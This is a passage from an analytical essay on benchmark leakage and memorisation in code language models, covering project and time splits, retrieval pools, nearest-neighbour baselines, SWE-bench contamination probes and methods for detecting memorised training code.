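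Two of the ten larger projects, TieFaces and geopackage-android, account for three quarters of PolyGlot's 6.15-point gain, though they have only 31 test functions between them. The other eight gain 1.9 points on average, just under the two points that Ahmed and Devanbu treat as the smallest reliable improvement. Over all test functions, however, PolyGlot with local data beat CodeT5 trained on other projects by about 3.7 points.

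A model can also use examples from the same project without further training. Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, put ten functions and their comments into the prompt of Codex, an early OpenAI code model. The average BLEU score rose from 21.74 with functions from other projects to 24.37 with older functions from the same project. Scores rose for all eight projects, though geopackage-android again accounted for more than half of the total gain.

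The evidence from method naming covers more projects. *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models* uses 47 Java projects. For each one, its tool finds the commit by which developers had written about 80% of the methods, and takes the training data from the project as it stood then. Methods written later serve for validation and testing, except those that duplicate a training method. The study compares three models trained on other projects, on other projects and then the test project, and on the test project alone. These are the F1 scores on large projects:

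| Model | Other projects | Other projects, then own | Own project only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTransformer | 40.9 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Code2Seq | 34.5 | 40.2 | 30.8 |
| TreeLSTM | 26.6 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

Fine-tuning on the project significantly improved CodeTransformer in 34 projects, made no clear difference in 11 and made it worse in 2. CodeTransformer is by far the largest of the three models and had already trained on more than 15 million methods, so local data was still useful after extensive earlier training.

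The models learned local style, among other things. In the project gocd, most test method names begin with "should" instead of the usual "test", and the fine-tuned models followed this convention. About a third of the names that CodeTransformer improved already occurred in the project's training data. A nearest-neighbour baseline could have exactly reproduced only that third, because the other names were new.

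Retrieval from the same project greatly improves code completion, but the evidence on time order is weaker. *Retrieval-augmented code completion for local projects using large language models* (Hostnik and Robnik-Šikonja, 2024) tested this on eight Python projects. Its program takes the last few lines before the cursor, finds the most similar passages in other files by Jaccard similarity, and adds those passages and the code that followed them to the model's input. For whole lines, exact match rose from 25.1% to 41.6% with a 164-million-parameter model and from 39.4% to 51.0% with a 15.5-billion-parameter model. The small model with retrieval did about as well as the large one without it.

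However, each of the eight projects is a single snapshot, so the retrieved code may be newer than the line the model has to complete. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that some of the gain could come from using newer code.

Hostnik and Robnik-Šikonja also measured what happens when the searched code contains the answer. They normally excluded the current file from the search, and with the small model, retrieval raised the share of characters correct before the first mistake from 53.0% to 67.7%. When they included the current file, with the line to be completed still in it, the share rose to 93.7%, so adding one file raised the score by more than legitimate retrieval had.

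None of these studies tests a pure nearest-neighbour baseline that retrieves only from a project's earlier examples. Etemadi and Monperrus restricted NNGen to the test commit's own project, but their data came from a random split, so NNGen could copy from commits made after the test commit.

### A commit in an old project and one in a new project

Suppose the benchmark contains two test commits from March 2020. One has the message "Bump version to 2.4" and comes from Kettle, the invented project from earlier, which has existed for years. The other has the message "release: 0.2" and comes from Beacon, an invented project that started in February 2020. A third project, Lantern, has a commit from November 2019 with the message "Update version number".

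The table shows which related commits a nearest-neighbour baseline could copy from. For the random split, we assume all commits except the two test commits are in training. For the split by project, Lantern is in training and the other two projects are in the test set. In every row, the Lantern commit is also available to the baseline.

| Retrieval pool | Kettle commits | Beacon commits |
|---|---|---|
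| Random split | "Bump version to 2.3" (June 2019), "Bump version to 2.5" (October 2020) | "release: 0.1" (February 2020), "release: 0.3" (October 2020) |
| Split by project | None | None |
| Split by time, cutoff 1 January 2020 | "Bump version to 2.3" | None |
| Everything before the test commit | "Bump version to 2.3" | "release: 0.1" |

For Kettle, the random split breaks the revision rule but hardly changes the result, because the old message is as good a match as the future one. The split by project changes the result a lot, because the baseline then retrieves "Update version number", although anyone working on Kettle could look up the message from June 2019.

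Beacon is more sensitive to the cutoff date. With a January cutoff, it is an unseen project under the split by time, but a pool that grows with each commit already contains its first release. If the test commit were that first release, only the random split could have a Beacon message in the training data to copy, and that message would have to come from a later commit.

A new project can take a long time to collect enough training examples. In the projects Ahmed and Devanbu examined for their fine-tuning study, the median time to reach 100 commented functions was 335 days for Java and 496 days for Python. A benchmark of mature projects will therefore overstate how much a tool can learn from a project's own data in the project's first year.

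### What a benchmark must state

General checklists already cover part of this. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, has a module on leakage that asks whether researchers kept training and test data separate. A retrieval score needs more detail, because the pool can contain information that the model never trained on. Readers need to know five things:

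- The intended use. "Generates commit messages" is too vague, since it covers both Kettle and Beacon.
- The cutoff date, separately for the model's training data and for the retrieval pool. A pool can be too old as well as too new. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) examines outdated code by keeping the task fixed and changing only the commit from which the retrieved snippet comes.
- The permitted pool, including whether the program may search the test project, its tests and the current file. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) describes a contest in which programs could search the project as it stood before the missing code existed. Each project appeared in only one of the practice, public and private sets. Entrants therefore could not tune their programs on the projects in the private set, but the programs could still read those projects'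 earlier code.
- The treatment of duplicates, with the matching method, the threshold and a reason based on the intended use. It also matters whether researchers removed them from the test set or from the pool.
- Whether all systems had equal access to the pool. Ma and colleagues tested their agent on the cleaned projects but let the rival retrieval methods search the versions with traces of the missing functions. Their agent still won, by 28.0% to 18.9% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The handicap makes the win more convincing, but the size of the lead is hard to interpret.

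*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) meets several of these requirements. It takes a snapshot of a project on a chosen date, builds a knowledge base only from material available before then, and bases its tasks on changes that developers merged later. It then runs the same agent with and without that knowledge base, keeping everything else the same. For NNGen and a neural model, equal access would mean that if NNGen may search Kettle's commits up to March 2020, the neural model may train on those commits or read them in its input.

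## Overlap when models are pretrained on public code

A model pretrained on public code has often been trained on projects from both sides of a benchmark's split. Even if a benchmark keeps every commit from a GitHub project in its test set, a large language model was probably trained on that project, so the split no longer separates projects in the model's training data from new ones.

Splitting by project still controls what the model sees in fine-tuning, which can matter a lot. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, fine-tuned UniXcoder, a model pretrained on code, to find security flaws in Java methods. Its F1 was 0.446 on a random split and 0.298 on a split by project.

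Pretraining also makes the comparison with a nearest-neighbour baseline less equal. NNGen could copy from about 26,000 commits, the same ones used to train the neural model it was compared with. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) reports that StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, was trained on 305 million files. If StarCoder beats a baseline that can search only a benchmark's training set, it may be better at writing code, or its pretraining data may have included the answers. In the earlier formula, N_n was the neural model's score on test examples without overlap, but for a pretrained model, some of those examples may overlap with the pretraining data.

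### When the training data are known

The simplest way to measure copying is to use a model whose training data are available in full. The training set of GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool, is secret, so Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022), in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, instead used a small network pretrained on about 2 million Java methods and fine-tuned on up to 838,000 more. They had it fill in missing blocks of two to six statements, then searched both training sets for the blocks it generated.

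In the version that copied most, 12.5% of the generated blocks were exact copies of training code, ignoring formatting and comments. The share was 2.3% for blocks of at least three statements and 0.1% for those of at least five. When the search also ignored differences in names and types, it matched about 80% of all blocks. Short pieces of Java have few possible structures, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of copying.

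Most exact copies of training code were wrong answers. In one case, the missing block displayed the message "No or poor internet connection." The network copied a nearly identical block from its training code, but that block displayed the text of the program's own error instead.

Copies still account for at least a quarter of the network's correct answers. It produced about 1,100 exact copies, of which about 130 (12%) were correct, and it filled in only about 500 blocks correctly in total. Ciniselli and colleagues had removed near-duplicate methods, but two different methods can contain the same block. Benchmark designers therefore need to search the training data for the missing part as well as the whole example.

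Ciniselli and colleagues concluded that tools like Copilot are very unlikely to copy whole functions. Their evidence supports this only weakly, because it came from a small network that got 3% of its answers right, and larger networks memorise more. More recent models have reproduced much longer passages.

### Searching an open corpus

StarCoder's developers published its training data, so Zhou and colleagues could search it for examples from 83 benchmarks. They used MinHash to make 1.7 trillion comparisons and flagged pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. Experienced programmers then read the flagged pairs and confirmed that 29% were duplicates.

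On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark's examples had a duplicate in StarCoder's training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages weight every benchmark equally. All of QuixBugs, which has only 40 faulty programs, was in the training data, and without it the Python average drops to about 2%. Some larger benchmarks also had high rates, including BigCloneBench (55.7%), which tests whether programs can recognise copied code.

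StarCoder may have trained on many of the benchmark projects despite the low averages, because the search looked only for copies of the test examples and not for other code from the same projects. It would count a neighbour like `test24` in the OpenDDAL project only if its text was similar enough to the test example. The search also compared benchmark examples with whole training files, so it could miss a short function inside a long file. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) cites an earlier search by Riddell and colleagues that found between 3.6% and 20.8% of reference solutions almost word for word in common training corpora.

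On APPS, a collection of competition-style programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter StarCoder model solved problems with a confirmed duplicate 4.9 times as often as the others. Zhou and colleagues found 108 such problems and report this as 10.8% of the benchmark, but they list its size as 10,000, which would make it 1.1%. The comparison has the same weakness as Allamanis's tests with and without duplicates, because the two groups contain different problems. Popular problems are more likely to have solutions online, and they may also be easier.

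### Recall of SWE-bench fixes

Most leading models have secret training data, so researchers test what the models can reproduce. Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, which tests whether programs can fix reported bugs in 12 popular Python projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of its tasks that software engineers checked for clarity and fairness.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see any of the project's code. These are average accuracies over the ten models, calculated from the scores in the paper's charts:

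| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports that do not mention file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 64% | 57% |
| Newer reports from the same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues argue that the models memorised individual tasks and also do better on the 12 SWE-bench projects in general. The scores support the first claim better, because the models did about as well on newer reports from the 12 projects as on reports from other projects. The paper's text makes the second claim look stronger by giving higher accuracies for the newer reports (50–68%) than its chart does (43–59%).

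The other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which have been public for years. Although they are outside the benchmark, they are probably in the training data, so the 50% result on them does not show how models would do on unseen code. The newer reports might also be harder, which would explain some of the 17-point gap without any memorisation.

In another test, Liang and colleagues gave eight models the code just before each part of a fix. The models reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 12% to 32% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some of these changes may be short enough to guess, and the test had no comparison group.

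### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having been trained on the solutions.

Engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these difficult tasks, or about 82. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for unrelated features. If no one could solve the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

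To test whether models had been trained on the solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix, and a separate model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate, so the test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

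Two benchmark faults, overlap with training data and tests that check unstated requirements, make each other worse. To pass one task from the web framework Django, a model had to add a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not require. GPT-5.2 solved it after noting in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A capable programmer who had never seen the later version would probably fail the task.

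OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on that benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Disguising a project

Another approach keeps the task but changes whatever a model might recognise about the project. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug. A name such as `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They ran each project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to check that it behaved as before and that the bug was still there.

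The disguise lowered the scores of four recent models on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Of the four changes, renaming lowered scores the most. The models also took more steps, over 80% of which went to exploring the project.

A name like `LedgerSuite` could make code harder to understand even for a reader who had never seen the original. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the same renaming on tasks created after the models' release. Success rates held up on those tasks, although the models still needed more steps. Memorisation is therefore a better explanation than confusing names for the drop on the older tasks. However, the older and newer tasks may also differ in how much their names help.

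### Recall and boilerplate

A model's output can match its training data even if the model hasn't memorised the matching passage. Much code is boilerplate, routine text that almost any programmer would write in the same place. For example, if a Java class has a field called `price`, its `getPrice` method will probably contain `return price;`.

To separate recall from good guessing, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared two versions of the same model. The target model had trained on a particular collection of code. The reference model was an earlier version from before that stage of training. Both received the start of a function and had to complete it. Let x be the original function, x_T the target's version and x_R the reference's version. For a similarity threshold τ, the function counts as memorised only if

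similarity(x, x_T) ≥ τ and similarity(x, x_R) < τ

At a BLEU similarity threshold of 0.75, the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 nearly reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions, and the reference model, which lacked the extra training, nearly reproduced 1.2%. Functions that only OLMo-3 reproduced made up 0.5% of the set, so a count based on similarity alone would have reported about three times as much memorisation. For Rust, the reference model reproduced 4.3% of the functions.

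The reference model is an imperfect control. It may have seen some of the same code in earlier training, which would hide real memorisation. The target model may also have improved at coding in general during the later stage, and some of that improvement would look like memorisation.

Text similarity can also miss memorised code. Meeus and colleagues ran the original and generated functions on the same inputs and compared the results. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model wrote a differently structured function that gave the same result on 80% of the inputs, although the BLEU similarity was only 0.26. The reference model's function never gave the same result. For the 32-billion-parameter model, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions fell into this category, depending on the dataset.

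Python functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had, on average, 83 counterparts with similar meaning in the training data but fewer than one with similar text. A nearest-neighbour baseline that compares words would therefore have trouble finding the source of such answers.

### Inferring exposure from behaviour

Researchers can rarely compare two versions of a commercial model. They can instead use membership inference to estimate, from a model's output, whether a particular example was in its training data.

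A simple way to check whether a model saw a piece of code in pretraining is to measure the model's perplexity on it, assuming that familiar text is more predictable. But common code is predictable too. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which this method was right only 40–50% of the time, no better than chance.

Zhao and colleagues built a more elaborate detector:

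1. They fine-tuned a "shadow" model on half of a sample of benchmark examples and kept the other half back.
2. They had the shadow model attempt all of the examples.
3. They trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart, using the code's similarity to the correct solution, its perplexity and whether it passed the tests.
4. They applied the classifier to the output of the model under investigation.

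The detector found over 65% of the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had confirmed in StarCoder's training data, so it missed under 35%. The reliability of a positive result also depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 examples were in the training data, and a detector catches 65% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 26 examples correctly and 96 wrongly, so nearly four in five of its flags would be false.

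If a detector uses correct answers as evidence of exposure, the examples it flags will tend to have high scores even if exposure had no effect. Using those scores to measure how much exposure helped would therefore be circular.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) look for memorisation by making small, gradually stronger changes to the prompt. They record the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next, which they call the memorisation advantage. Performance should drop suddenly if the model depends on the exact wording, and decline slowly if it has learned to solve the problem.

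Across eight open models, the drops were unexpectedly small on two benchmarks that many researchers suspect of leakage. Scores were 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. Scores were below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may be generalising on both benchmarks.

A small drop in performance is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. A model that does badly on the original problems can't drop much, and one trained on many variants of a solution may reproduce it despite a changed prompt. A large drop is also ambiguous because, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, the model may simply lack the knowledge to solve the altered problem.

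### Overlap without success

Evidence that a model has memorised code does not prove that its score is inflated. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to build entire projects from a written description, without internet access. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a real GitHub project but has new tests, and a model must pass all of them to solve the task.

Ding and colleagues measured overlap with the original project by 12-gram containment. If G is the collection of all 12-token sequences in the generated code and R is the same for the original, then

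containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% containment | Difference in solve rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 23% | 0 | – |

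Boilerplate cannot explain a containment of 98%, because GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 14% on the same tasks. Some Claude models evidently reproduced large amounts of the original code. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many tasks with very little overlap, so a model could score high without recalling the original code.

It was also not sufficient. Claude Fable 5 did no better on the tasks where most of its code matched the original. The differences for the other two models are small given how few tasks are in each group. With 25 tasks and a solve rate near 65%, the standard error is almost ten percentage points. The familiar projects may also have been harder, which would hide a benefit from memorisation.

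The containment formula helps explain how a model can copy and still fail, because it divides by the amount of generated code rather than the size of the original. If a model writes 100 sequences and 90 of them occur in a project with 1,000, containment is 90%, but the model has reproduced only 9% of the project. Most models wrote much less code than the originals contain.

Maveli and colleagues similarly found that models often failed tests on well-known algorithms, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Published code for these algorithms is so common that the models had almost certainly trained on it. Yet 15 models, most with 7 to 34 billion parameters, passed only 41.2% of the tests on average. Changing the input format for the same algorithm could lower a model's score by more than ten points.

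In *JavaVulBench*, older examples did not even go with higher scores. Szolnoki and Antal checked whether each security flaw became public before or after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. They call the later flaws the clean subset. These are the F1 scores of the four models they describe as strongest:

| Model | All examples | Clean subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.528 |
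| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.296 | 0.323 |

The paper's text says that all four models did better on the clean subset, but its reported score for DeepSeek-v3 is lower there. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older flaws are harder to detect. The evidence is weak either way, because they tested the models on only 200 methods. About an eighth of the full test set predates GPT-4o's cutoff, so the full and clean sets used to score it may differ by only about 25 methods.

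### Release dates and continuing projects

Many newer benchmarks split data by time rather than by project, using only tasks created after a model's release. This keeps the exact task and its official solution out of the training data, but the model may still have seen the project. For example, if a model's training data end in January 2026 and a test uses a Kettle commit from March, the model may have trained on years of Kettle's history, including "Bump version to 2.4" and every earlier message like it.

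The SWE-bench results fit this distinction. Models did worse on newer bug reports from the same 12 projects, but they still named the right file about half the time without being given any code. Clues in the reports could account for some of that, but giving an exact path would usually require information about how the project arranges its files.

Dates can also mislead when the label is newer than the code. *JavaVulBench* uses the date the flaw became public. The faulty method may have been on GitHub for years by then, so a model could have trained on the code without learning that it was unsafe.

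Whether this remaining overlap is a flaw depends on the intended use, as it did for smaller models. A developer who works on Django benefits from a model trained on Django's code, and tasks dated after the cutoff are a fair test of that use. A company with private code needs to know how a model performs on projects outside its training data, and the safest test of that uses private projects. SWE-bench Pro includes some private repositories, but the 80.3% pass rate comes from its public tasks.

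### Copying from the whole pretraining corpus

None of these studies compares a model's score with that of a nearest-neighbour baseline that can copy from the model's entire pretraining corpus. Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's corpus, but only to count duplicates.

Their counts still allow a rough estimate for two sets of short Python problems. They confirmed duplicates for 3 of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 4 of the 974 in MBPP, so copying those would solve at most 1.8% and 0.4% of the problems. StarCoder solved 33.6% and 52.7%. Even if a better search found usable answers for 20.8% of the problems, the top of the range from Riddell and colleagues, copying whole solutions couldn't explain all of StarCoder's results, although it could explain more than half of its successes on HumanEval.

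The result could differ for commit messages or test assertions, where short answers recur and the wording varies by project. More than a third of the assertions in the earlier benchmark had an exact match in a much smaller retrieval pool. A pool of millions of files would contain more correct answers but also more misleading neighbours. NNGen gained nothing from searching other projects when it could already search the right one.

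A fair comparison would need a model with open training data and a baseline that is allowed to search all of that data. Researchers could then apply the two-step removal described earlier to the baseline's pool. Removing a project from the model's training data is harder because the model has to be retrained. Without retraining, the baseline would lose access to the project while the model kept whatever it had learned from it.
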